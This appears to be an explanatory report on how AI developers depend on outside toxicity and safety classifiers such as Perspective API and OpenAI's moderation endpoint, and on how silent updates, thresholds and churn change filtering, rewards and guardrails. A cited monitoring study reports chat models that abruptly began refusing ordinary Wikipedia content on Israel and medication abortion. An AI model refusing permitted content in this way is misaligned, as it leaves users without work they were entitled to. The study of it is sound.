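# Dependence of AI safety filtering and training on externally maintained classifiers

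## Where outside classifiers sit in an AI pipeline

A classifier is a program that judges a piece of text or an image, for instance by estimating how likely readers are to find a comment abusive. Developers of AI systems use classifiers to remove harmful text from training data, to score a model's answers during training, and to block harmful requests and replies in finished products. Many use a classifier that another party built and maintains. An external classifier here means a model, word list, hash list or AI judge that labels content for a pipeline (the chain of steps from raw data to a working product) and is maintained by a party outside the pipeline owner's control. That party can retrain, replace or withdraw the classifier. The owner's filter may then remove different documents, or the product may block different messages, even though the owner has changed nothing.

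Google's Jigsaw unit has run Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer, since 2017. The API has had more than 1,000 partners and almost two billion uses a day, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Its last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

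OpenAI has offered a free moderation endpoint since 2022. A developer's program sends it text or images and receives verdicts in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) names the writing assistant Grammarly and the audio company ElevenLabs as users.

### Scores and thresholds

Some classifiers return a label, others a score, usually between 0 and 1. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared seven systems that filter training data or guard finished models. Two were word lists, which only show whether a sentence contains a listed word. Two were trained classifiers that return scores. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the research model MD-Judge return "safe" or "unsafe" with a category of harm, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial",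 for text whose safety depends on context or policy. A user who needs a yes-or-no answer has to decide how to count that third label. Stranisci and colleagues counted it as unsafe, but a more permissive user could count it as safe.

The pipeline flags content when the classifier's score is above a set threshold. Suppose a reader writes "Only a fool would have published this" under a news article, and the classifier returns 0.62. The pipeline flags the comment if the threshold is 0.5 but lets it through if the threshold is 0.7. The classifier's user normally picks the threshold, but the supplier controls the score. If the supplier retrains the model and the same comment now gets 0.47, it passes at 0.5 even though the user has changed nothing.

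Sources disagree about what the 0.62 means. In a GitHub thread, a user of the open toxicity classifier Detoxify quoted Perspective's documentation, in which a score of 0.8 indicates that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading. They point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, so a score measures neither how far annotators agree nor how common toxic text is in any real collection. If they are right, 0.62 is a position on one model's own scale, and a threshold tuned on that scale may not mean the same thing on another model's. The word "toxic" also has no fixed meaning outside the service. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines it as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion. That definition suits a comment section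 better than a web page or a chatbot's answer.

Users have set thresholds ranging from 0.05 to 0.95. The Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, a plug-in for newspaper comment sections, rejects comments with a Perspective score above 0.8 unless the site changes the setting. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tried five thresholds between 0.3 and 0.95 for filtering training documents. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports filters at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and acknowledges that these remove documents the classifier is uncertain about.

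The choice of threshold can greatly change how much text a classifier removes. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training corpus, reports that a threshold of 0.4 on its toxicity classifiers removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent of the content, while a threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1 to 34.9 percent. At a threshold as low as 0.0004, a change in the fourth decimal place of a score can reverse a decision.

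Some pipelines avoid a single fixed cut-off. The Swiss project behind *Apertus* (2025), a family of open multilingual models, trained its own toxicity classifiers and dropped the highest-scoring 5 percent of documents in each language. This rule removes the same share of documents even if every score drifts upward, though a new classifier could still put different documents in the top 5 percent. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a software library for preparing training data, uses two thresholds instead. Its example configuration accepts text whose highest Detoxify score is below 0.1, rejects text above 0.5, and can send text in between to a general language model. It would reject the invented comment at 0.62 and could send it to the language model at 0.47. Skipping the language model for easy cases saves money, but the pipeline then depends on two outside models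 instead of one.

### Three points of use

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which developers usually filter beforehand. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) groups the filters by whether they use web addresses, listed words or a classifier. Developers remove documents that match a list or score above a threshold, then train on the rest. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a blocklist alone removed 8.42 percent of pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of documents for a later training phase. Letting a classifier overrule the blocklist in the later phase reduced the share removed to 4.96 percent.

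The filter removes data before the model is trained, and correcting a bad filter means retraining on different data. Outsiders often cannot tell which filter a developer used. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports and found eight kinds of filtering strategy. For ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a strategy, so some dependence on outside classifiers is undeclared.

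After pretraining, developers train the model to give better answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer, and developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will like. The main model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. An external classifier can supply all or part of this score, which is called the reward signal. For example, a developer might subtract a toxicity score from a helpfulness score. An answer with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.62 for toxicity would then get a reward of 0.28. If the supplier's new version of the classifier lowered the toxicity score to 0.47, the same answer would get 0.43.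 Training uses the score directly, without a threshold, so a change too small to alter any filter's decision still alters what the model learns.

Developers also put classifiers around a finished model. Such a guardrail checks the user's input, the model's reply, or both, and can block a message, route it to a person or another system, or log it. With OpenAI's service, a developer can request a reply and moderation scores for both the input and the reply in a single call. The model still replies as usual, and OpenAI's *Moderation* guide advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as an automatic block, so the developer's code determines what happens to a flagged message.

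An upstream change affects these uses at different times. A guardrail that calls a hosted service uses the new version from the next message. A training run may switch to it partway through, so that early and late answers are rewarded on different scales. A finished dataset is unaffected until somebody adds a newly filtered batch of documents.

### Who can change the classifier

External classifiers come in several forms, and the form largely settles who can change one and whether the user would notice.

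A supplier has the most control when it hosts the classifier behind an alias, a model name that it can point to a new model. OpenAI's `omni-moderation-latest` is an alias, and only OpenAI can change the model behind it. In its guide, OpenAI writes that it plans to upgrade that model continuously and warns that custom policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". After an upgrade, a user's code would still run and the response would have the same fields, so the user would notice only by reading announcements or by rescoring the same texts and comparing the results. Some users may not know they are using an alias, because it is the default in a guardrail library from Mozilla.ai, as the library's page on *OpenAI Moderation* shows. Changes to Perspective were even harder to track. Hartmann and colleagues write that Jigsaw retrained it without offering fixed versions or a log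 of changes, and announced updates only in a group that, by its own account, could not cover them all.

A supplier can also host a snapshot, a dated version that it says will not change while it is on offer. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one. Because the supplier still runs the model, the user cannot inspect it and has to rely on that promise. If the supplier withdraws the snapshot and its name stops working, requests fail and the user finds out quickly. A fixed version also keeps its original weaknesses. In a sheet dated June 2026, OpenAI reports evaluations from the model's release in September 2024 and notes that they do not cover more recent datasets or models.

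Users have more control over classifiers they can download as model files, such as Detoxify, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. The author can publish a new version or take the old one down, but neither step changes a copy on the user's own disk. However, a pipeline that downloads the file by name each time it starts will use whatever the author has put there, and the user would have to compare checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) to detect a change.

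Lists are easier to inspect. Many developers have filtered with a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", and C4, a widely used corpus of web text, originally left out every document containing any word on it. According to Arnett and colleagues, FineWeb and the Llama 3 training data leave out pages whose addresses appear on blacklists such as UT1. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, attributes UT1 to the Université Toulouse Capitole. AI & Human Rights Index's *Blacklists UT1* describes it as regularly updated, so two developers who use it to filter the same crawl a year apart may well remove different pages. But a user who keeps the old copy can compare it with the new one line by line.

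Hash lists consist of fingerprints computed from known images or links. In 2024 the non-profit research organisation LAION cleaned a dataset of 5.8 billion image links using more than 16 million hashes from two child-protection bodies, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and further hashes from the Stanford Internet Observatory. LAION (2024) reports 2,236 matches, which it removed without opening any of the links. It also concluded that its existing filters were not reliable enough alone. A user can see that a hash list has grown, but not what a given entry stands for, and so has to trust the body that compiled it. This trust is reasonable because a dataset builder cannot lawfully or decently collect child abuse images to make its own list.

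The last form is a general language model that the user instructs to act as a judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in this role, under a model name without a date. The definition of harm then depends on both the user's instructions and the model, so either the user or the model's provider can change the verdicts. Such a change is hard to notice because the judge may answer the same question differently even when nobody has altered anything.

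### Two cases at the edge of the definition

A classifier is external if the team that trains the model cannot refuse or delay an update to it, even if both belong to the same company. Google and DeepMind have both reported filtering training data with Perspective, which is maintained by Jigsaw, another part of Google. Arnett and colleagues note that the developers of PaLM 2, a 2023 Google language model, used a fixed version of Perspective, which Jigsaw did not offer to the public. This suggests that some Google teams could control when the classifier changed, and for the PaLM 2 team it behaved much like an internal one. A Google team that used the public service would be in the same position as any outside user, though it might get a faster answer to its complaints.

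The other case is a downloaded file that never changes because its author has stopped maintaining it. Strictly speaking, it is no longer externally maintained. Nobody can retrain it without the user's knowledge, and it will give the same text the same score in ten years. But Hartmann and colleagues, who strongly criticize Jigsaw's unannounced retraining, accept that new slurs and coded language made some updating necessary. A classifier that is never updated will miss more of these every year, and it can also misjudge text unlike the kind it was designed for. Arnett and colleagues ran a classifier for modern web text on historical documents and found that it tended to give higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and seemed too sensitive to words like "fear" and "army".

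In practice, a classifier is external if, when it began to fail, the pipeline's owner would have to wait for a new release, which may never come. Once the owner has the data, licence and staff to retrain it, the classifier has become the owner's own. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) is a borderline case. The researchers trained their own toxicity classifier but built it to reproduce the performance of Jigsaw's Perspective, so they control the file but still depend indirectly on Jigsaw's idea of what is toxic.

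## How the dependence becomes hidden

A developer can depend on an external classifier without knowing it, and the people who use the developer's model are usually even less likely to find out. This happens when nobody recorded the dependence, when the record omits the classifier's version, or when the developer inherited the dependence from someone else.

A dependence goes unrecorded when a team filters its data with a classifier and does not document that step. The record is also incomplete if a team reports using Perspective API but gives no version or date. Jigsaw has retrained Perspective, so the name alone does not identify the model that removed the documents. A team can also depend on a classifier second-hand, through labels, datasets or models that somebody made with it. For example, a developer who downloads a corpus that another group cleaned with Perspective in 2022 depends on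 Perspective as it was in 2022, even though the developer's own code never calls the service.

A team can always record which classifiers it calls, but it can record their versions only if the suppliers publish them. Perspective had no published version, so Hartmann and colleagues had to log the time of each query when they scored 77 datasets with it in 2026. Some classifiers, such as Llama Guard, take their definition of harm from a written prompt, so a complete record must include the prompt as well as the model's version. Second-hand dependence is the hardest to document because only the people who made the corpus know which classifiers they used, and they may not have kept a record.

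### An older problem in software engineering

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by engineers at Google, describes much of this. Technical debt is the extra work that building software quickly creates later. The paper argues that machine learning adds debt of its own, which is hard to see because it lies in the connections between systems rather than in any one system's code.

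One of these problems comes from what Sculley and colleagues call an unstable data dependency. A system relies on a signal from another system, and the signal changes over time, either because the model producing it keeps learning or because a different team owns it. Both are true of many external classifiers. Sculley and colleagues warn that even an improvement to the signal can do harm, because the receiving system may have adapted to the old errors. Suppose a classifier scores every comment about religion 0.2 too high, and a news site has raised its threshold for those comments from 0.6 to 0.8 to compensate. If the supplier then corrects the error, an abusive comment that used to score 0.9 scores 0.7, which is below the site's threshold, and the site publishes it.

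The paper also describes undeclared consumers, people who use a model's output without the model owner's knowledge. Typically, one team in a company writes its model's predictions to a file and another team starts reading the file. The owner then cannot foresee what a change to the model will break. Suppliers of public classifiers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Jigsaw granted access to Perspective on application, so it could know who held a key. But anyone can download a public dataset that contains Perspective scores, and a notice to key holders would not reach people who only use the dataset.

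A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, can list the other code a program relies on. Sculley and colleagues point out that comparable tools for data are far less common. They also object to storing predictions as bare numbers. If a dataset records a toxicity score only as 0.62, a later user cannot tell which model produced it. Adding columns for the classifier's name, its version and the date of scoring would preserve that information.

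The paper's remedies include access controls, which prevent undeclared use of a signal, and frozen copies of a signal, which have to be maintained and can go stale. These suit a company that owns both the signal and the system that uses it. An outside user cannot freeze a model that runs on the supplier's computers. The paper draws on its authors' experience and does not measure how common any of these problems are.

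### How a comment filter became a standard measure

Perspective is the best-documented example because Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers for its users. They found 768 records and obtained the full text of 397 papers, of which 229 used or studied Perspective. They found another 12 by tracing datasets back to the papers that introduced them, for a total of 241. The true number is probably higher, because the database search missed those 12 and the researchers could not obtain 57 other papers.

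Eighteen of the 241 papers are critiques of Perspective. In 83 others, researchers used it as a baseline for comparison with a new abuse detector. Another 50 are social science studies that measured toxicity in online discussion. Researchers used Perspective to evaluate language models in 61 papers and to filter training data in 29. One author assigned these categories by hand, mostly from short passages around each mention of the tool. A language model that checked the work agreed on whether to include a paper in 97.2 percent of cases, but on the type of use in only 80.3 percent, so the total is more reliable than the breakdown.

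Excluding the critiques and the baseline studies, 140 papers used Perspective as a measuring instrument. If Perspective misjudged a type of comment, a paper's conclusion about online debate or a model's safety could also be wrong, and readers could not tell from the published figures.

The survey covers published research, so it misses companies that used the tool without writing about it. Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* attributes to Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, the claim that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. In her quoted remarks, she names the four companies only in connection with evaluation and describes filtering as something a developer might do, so the claim about filtering is weaker. Still, when a developer has disclosed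 no filtering strategy, as with GPT-4, a supplier's remark to a journalist may be the best public evidence.

Hartmann and colleagues attribute Perspective's wide adoption mainly to factors other than accuracy. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, after a surge in online abuse and in the year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. The service was free and responded in about a tenth of a second. It accepted text without preparation, returned a single number that looked easy to interpret, and came to cover 18 languages. Google's name helped, as did Jigsaw's earlier work with Wikimedia and the New York Times's adoption of a moderation tool built with Jigsaw. Jigsaw also published more documentation than most commercial suppliers. In realistic tests, Perspective performed poorly but still beat academic hate-speech models.

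After that, the tool's popularity became a reason to use it. Two prominent test suites for language models, RealToxicityPrompts and HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), relied on Perspective scores. A researcher who wanted to compare a new model with published results had to use Perspective too, even if a better classifier was available, and the new paper added another Perspective result for later researchers to compare against. This history is plausible, but it was inferred from the tool's record and the literature, and researchers were not asked why they had chosen Perspective.

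### One tool that labels, filters and grades

The wide use of one classifier created a further problem, which Hartmann and colleagues call circular evaluation. To train a new toxicity classifier, researchers need many examples labelled as toxic or not toxic. Some produced these labels by applying a threshold, such as 0.7, to Perspective's scores, and often did not report the threshold. They then trained a model on the labels and tested it against Perspective's own output or a benchmark that Perspective had labelled.

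Developers of language models also filtered training data with Perspective, and could then use it to evaluate the finished model. In RealToxicityPrompts, as Vasserman explains, a tester gives the model the beginnings of sentences chosen to provoke toxic completions, then measures the model's toxicity by scoring its completions with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues describe the filtering separately from the labelling and testing, but they object to both because the same tool shapes what a model learns and is then used to evaluate the result.

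Testing new classifiers against Perspective's labels hides the errors in those labels and can rank a worse classifier above a better one. Suppose Perspective labels 100 comments and careful human readers judge 20 of the labels wrong. A new classifier that copies every label, including the mistakes, agrees with Perspective on all 100 comments, while one that matches the human readers every time agrees on only 80.

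Filtering hides a classifier's errors by removing the text that would reveal them. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. A developer who filtered training data with that version would have removed many such sentences, leaving the model fewer examples of how people write them. Scoring the model with Perspective would not expose the loss, because the score covers only what the model writes. If the model did write such a sentence, Perspective might mark it as toxic, giving the developer a reason to filter more strictly. Jigsaw published this failure, and Vasserman says it later added harmless examples containing words such as "gay" to Perspective's training data and tested for the bias.

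Human labels can provide a separate check on the classifier, because human readers do not share all of its mistakes. A second classifier may help less than it seems. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so it inherited Jigsaw's idea of what is toxic. Agreement between Detoxify and Perspective about a comment is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two tools with separate origins.

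Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this loop is qualitative. They show that researchers used Perspective for each of these jobs, but they do not follow a single model through labelling, filtering and grading to measure how much error each step added. Their survey puts each paper in a single category, so it does not count the models that Perspective both filtered and graded. The reasoning is sound wherever one tool did both jobs, but nobody has established how often that happened or how much harm it did. Hartmann and colleagues also warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors. Jigsaw, unlike most competitors, published enough for outsiders to find Perspective's faults.

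### What model providers disclose about changes

Many developers now use a general language model as a judge, or rely on the filters that a provider puts around such a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what providers tell the public when these systems change. It defines an update as silent if the provider does not tie the change to a named version and a date. An undisclosed change to a safety classifier counts as silent even if the language model itself stays the same.

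The scorecard covers nine companies that offer their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It has 29 questions on topics including version names, release notes, model retirement and safety evaluations. One question is whether the release notes disclose changes to refusals, safety filters or content policy. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. Meta scored lowest, with 8, and OpenAI highest, with 23. Cohere scored 22, but two questions did not apply to it, so its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's.

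The individual answers are more useful than the totals to someone who relies on an outside model.

| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models version names or dates | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents a snapshot that a user can select | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
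| Names the exact snapshot that it tested for safety | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model they reach is the one it tested | 0 |

Eight of the nine providers publish release notes, but these cover new models and prices more reliably than changes to existing models. The paper is inconsistent about how many providers document such changes, giving both three and four. Anthropic is the only provider that names the snapshot it tested, and even then users have to trust the company that the same model answers their requests.

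DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases over nineteen months. A team that used it to judge training data throughout that period, and recorded only the name, could not tell which release had judged which document. DeepSeek's public notes would help only if the team had also recorded the date of each judgment.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven companies that host models, most of which offer models made by others, on four criteria specific to hosting. Six met three of the criteria and Fireworks AI met two. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that is absent from OpenAI's own service. A developer who moves an application from OpenAI's service to Azure therefore acquires a classifier along with the hosting, even though the model's name is the same.

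The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available under their hashes. A user who saves the hash can later check that the files are identical. No other company in the sample offered this.

Users could try to detect changes by testing a model repeatedly, but their contracts may forbid it. The audit counts six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere's terms do so expressly, while the other five providers prohibit certain competitive uses. It is unclear whether these clauses cover a customer who rescores a few hundred texts each week to see whether a filter has changed. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models under a clause of this kind in July 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons.

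One person scored the providers and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score, but nobody else scored them independently. The scores also measure only public disclosure, so a company with a low score may keep excellent internal records. The sample did not include specialist suppliers such as Jigsaw.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure. A provider would have to repeat its safety evaluation if a change shifted a model's abilities or refusals beyond a set limit, and update its documentation if the model's behaviour drifted by a smaller but measurable amount. It would also have to log, within a fixed time, any change to a component of the deployed system, such as a classifier or a system prompt (the standing instructions a provider gives a model). They also want legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

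The rule about components would help users of a guardrail most, because it applies whether or not anybody has measured a change in behaviour. It would not cover reward models or classifiers that filtered the training data, because the proposal lists only parts of the deployed system. Providers would probably object to the cost. The authors also concede that a company could keep its results steady on the known tests while behaviour drifted elsewhere, and they suggest changing the tests regularly or keeping some private.

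### What inventories and laws would record

A useful record of a training-data filter could fit on one line: the classifier's name and version, the threshold, and the date it scored the documents. The software industry already records similar information in a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components with details such as their versions and licences. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) describes extending the idea to AI, where the list can also include models, datasets and evaluation materials. An open-source tool from the security organisation OWASP generates such lists for models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. But if a model's publisher never mentioned a filter, such a tool would have little to infer it from.

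The framework in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) would record which datasets a developer used and how the developer transformed them, and would link these records to the model cryptographically. Filtering is a transformation, so the records could include the classifier. The cryptographic link can show that nobody has since altered the dataset, but not which version of a classifier filtered it, unless someone recorded the version.

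Government guidance is less demanding. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary minimum list of contents for an AI inventory. The inventory should give the version of each model in a system, or "unknown" if the producer supplies none, so a guardrail model that forms part of the product would have a version entry. For datasets, the inventory should list the software used to create and modify them, such as labelling and filtering tools, but there is no entry for the tools' versions. The guidance mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a training method but has no entry for the reward model. A developer could fill in these fields with "filtered with Perspective API" and "RLHF", and a reader would be unable to identify either classifier.

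In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners updated their general guidance on software inventories, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which covers all software, including AI. Inventories should give each component's version or state that it is unknown. However, the guidance defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. A chatbot that sends every message to a guardrail arguably needs the guardrail. But it runs without the classifier that filtered its training data a year earlier or the reward model that scored its answers, so neither clearly belongs in the inventory.

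CISA also leaves open how to treat hosted services. They change so often that issuing a new inventory after every change could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer, but they are also the services whose versions users find hardest to discover. One answer the agency mentions is to let customers retrieve the current inventory automatically.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s voluntary framework for managing AI risk calls for documenting "information about data, system inputs, AI system design, model development, and system outputs," as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). A description of a filter or reward model would fit under "model development", but the quoted passage does not mention versions, so a developer could follow it by writing only that the data had passed through a toxicity filter.

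The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education or law enforcement, to prepare technical documentation. The Act's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum contents. Point 2(a), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in full, covers the steps taken to develop the system, including, where relevant, how the provider used, integrated or modified "pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties". An outside classifier that filtered data or supplied a reward seems to fit this description, so the provider would have to disclose it. However, the point on its own does not expressly require the provider to state the classifier's version, and it does not clearly cover a classifier that somebody else used on a dataset before the provider acquired it.

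The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, delayed the start of these duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. It also simplifies documentation for smaller companies.

Documentation written at launch also goes out of date when a supplier retrains its classifier. Abraham and Bucknall write that current governance frameworks attach duties to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining them. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models offer a numerical test based on the computing power used to modify a model, but it mainly addresses further training. Replacing one guardrail with another takes almost no computing power, so such a test would miss it even if the new guardrail blocked twice as many messages.

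## Silent changes and how to measure them

A silent change is a change in a classifier's behaviour that the supplier did not tell users about. Suppliers disclose so little about their updates that users often have to find these changes themselves. The first sign is usually an odd figure in the user's own records. For example, a news site that flagged 5 percent of readers' comments in May may find that it flagged 8 percent in June.

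A site may flag more comments because the supplier retrained the classifier, because a bitter election campaign made the comments worse, or because someone at the site lowered the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6. The meaning of the category can also shift. If readers come to resent a word they used to tolerate, the classifier still gives it the same score, and the site misses more abuse without any change in its figures. If the supplier decides to count that word as abusive, it has to change the classifier, and the change is silent unless the supplier announces it.

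The site can find out what happened by running May's comments through the classifier again in June and applying the old threshold. Any different decisions must come from the classifier, because the text and the threshold haven't changed. If the comments get their old scores, the change came from the commenters or the site's own settings. Some classifiers return slightly different scores for identical requests, so the site should also score the comments twice on the same day to measure this variation.

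Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran a continuous test of this kind in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They saved fixed revisions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. Every week they sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, and every two weeks they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat them. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing many more of the pages related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion. The researchers describe these changes as unannounced. Both were changes in refusals by chat models, but the same method works for classifiers.

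The researchers also changed their own procedure from 15 August, shortening and retrying any page that a model refused as too long. This could only reduce refusals, so it does not explain the increase, but a procedural change that increased refusals could have looked like a change in the model.

Rescoring can also show that nothing has changed. Dai and colleagues took inputs whose results other researchers had recorded in July 2024 and ran them through OpenAI's older alias, `text-moderation-latest`. The outputs matched, even though OpenAI could have pointed the alias to a new model at any time.

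### Churn

A user who has scored the same inputs with two versions of a classifier can count how many decisions changed. Let sᵥ(x) be the score that version v gives to input x, and let t be the user's threshold. The decision is 1 (flagged) if sᵥ(x) is greater than t, and 0 otherwise. Churn is the probability that versions 1 and 2 make different decisions about the same input. Either the new version drops a flag or it adds one, and it cannot do both to the same input, so the two probabilities add up:

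churn = P(s₁(x) > t and s₂(x) ≤ t) + P(s₁(x) ≤ t and s₂(x) > t)

Let D (dropped) be the share of inputs that only the old version flags, A (added) the share that only the new version flags, and B the share that both flag. The old version flags B + D of the inputs and the new one flags B + A, so the flag rate changes by A − D, while churn is A + D.

Suppose the old version flags 100 out of 1,000 comments. The new version drops 40 of those flags and flags 40 other comments instead. The flag rate is still 10 percent, but 80 comments have changed labels, so churn is 8 percent. Someone who watched only the flag rate would miss this. The flag rate can never change by more than the churn, and it changes by that much only if all the flips go in the same direction.

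Accuracy can hide changes in the same way. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier with 90 percent accuracy and a replacement with 91 percent. In the best case, the replacement keeps every correct answer and fixes errors on 1 percent of inputs, so churn is 1 percent. In the worst case, it fixes all the old errors, on 10 percent of inputs, but makes new ones on another 9 percent, so churn is 19 percent. Churn cannot be higher because two versions can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) gives the general rule that churn is at most the sum of the two error rates.

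When a supplier announces that its new version is one point more accurate, users learn very little about how many decisions will change. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that churn without a gain in accuracy can needlessly disrupt systems built around the first model. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes that operators of language-model systems report "update drift" as well as cost and other measures.

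A churn figure applies only to one threshold and one set of inputs. A small change in scores may flip no decisions on a site where most comments score near 0 or 1, but many on a site with a lot of borderline comments. Churn is also of little use for a reward signal, which has no threshold. The average absolute change in score is a better measure there, and using absolute values keeps rises and falls from canceling out.

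### Perspective's scores, 2020 and 2023

The most widely cited measurement of a change in a toxicity classifier used RealToxicityPrompts, a test suite in which language models complete the beginnings of sentences. It contains about 100,000 sentences from web text, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. Each sentence is split into a prompt and a continuation, which have separate Perspective scores. The published scores date from before September 2020. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023).

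| Prompts | Published scores (before September 2020) | New scores (February 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (above 0.5) | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Total | 99,016 | 99,151 |
| Average score | 0.29 | 0.19 |

About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a 49 percent fall in the number of toxic prompts, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the counts in Pozzobon and colleagues' table give a fall of 46 percent (10,068 out of 21,744). The higher figure may come from rounding, because the text gives the new count as "around 11K", and a fall from 21,744 to 11,000 would be 49 percent.

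The paper does not report churn, but its table allows an estimate. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell by 10,068 even though 232 were newly scored as toxic, so about 10,300 must have flipped the other way. That makes about 10,532 flips, or 10.6 percent of the prompts. The count is approximate because the two totals differ by 135. TensorFlow's *RealToxicityPrompts* lists 99,442 prompts, and that total also gives 10.6 percent. The rescored files are public in Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*, so matching them to the published scores would give an exact count.

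The flag rate fell 10.2 points, from 22.0 to 11.8 percent. The drop is almost as large as the churn because nearly every flip was from flagged to unflagged. In this case, a user who watched only the flag rate would have noticed the change.

The same change in the classifier would have had an even larger effect at a higher threshold. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the complete sentences, 24,947 scored 0.5 or more, down from the original 50,000, so a user with that threshold would have lost about half of the flags. Only 5,228 scored 0.75 or more, down from the original 25,000, so a user with that threshold would have lost about four-fifths.

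Perspective's other scores changed too. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores, which is the average distance scores would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. It was 0.189 for threats, 0.097 for toxicity and 0.046 for flirtation. This measure can miss changes to individual texts. If two equally large groups of comments swapped scores, the distribution would stay the same and the distance would be zero.

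Jigsaw researchers made some of this change public in a 2022 paper about a new generation of the model. An attentive user could therefore have known that Perspective had changed since 2020, but not which version had produced a particular score.

### How much churn is chance?

Some decisions would change even if a supplier retrained the same model on the same data. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a number called the random seed. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained one toxicity classifier 40 times and changed only the seed. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model of the same type. On average, two of these versions classified 8.3 percent of the test texts differently. When they repeated the experiment with a classifier trained on Jigsaw's public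 data, the figure was 6.9 percent.

The more versions there are, the more texts are affected. For 34 percent of the test texts, including some on which all the human annotators had agreed, at least one of the 35 versions gave a different result from the others. The test sets were deliberately difficult, though, and the published model was right on only 58 to 83 percent of the texts, depending on the set. Ordinary comments would probably produce fewer differences.

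The 10.6 percent churn in Perspective's scores is not far above these figures, although the texts were different and the comparison is rough. But about 10,300 of the flips went one way and 232 went the other, whereas a change of seed alone should produce about as many flips in each direction on a random sample of text.

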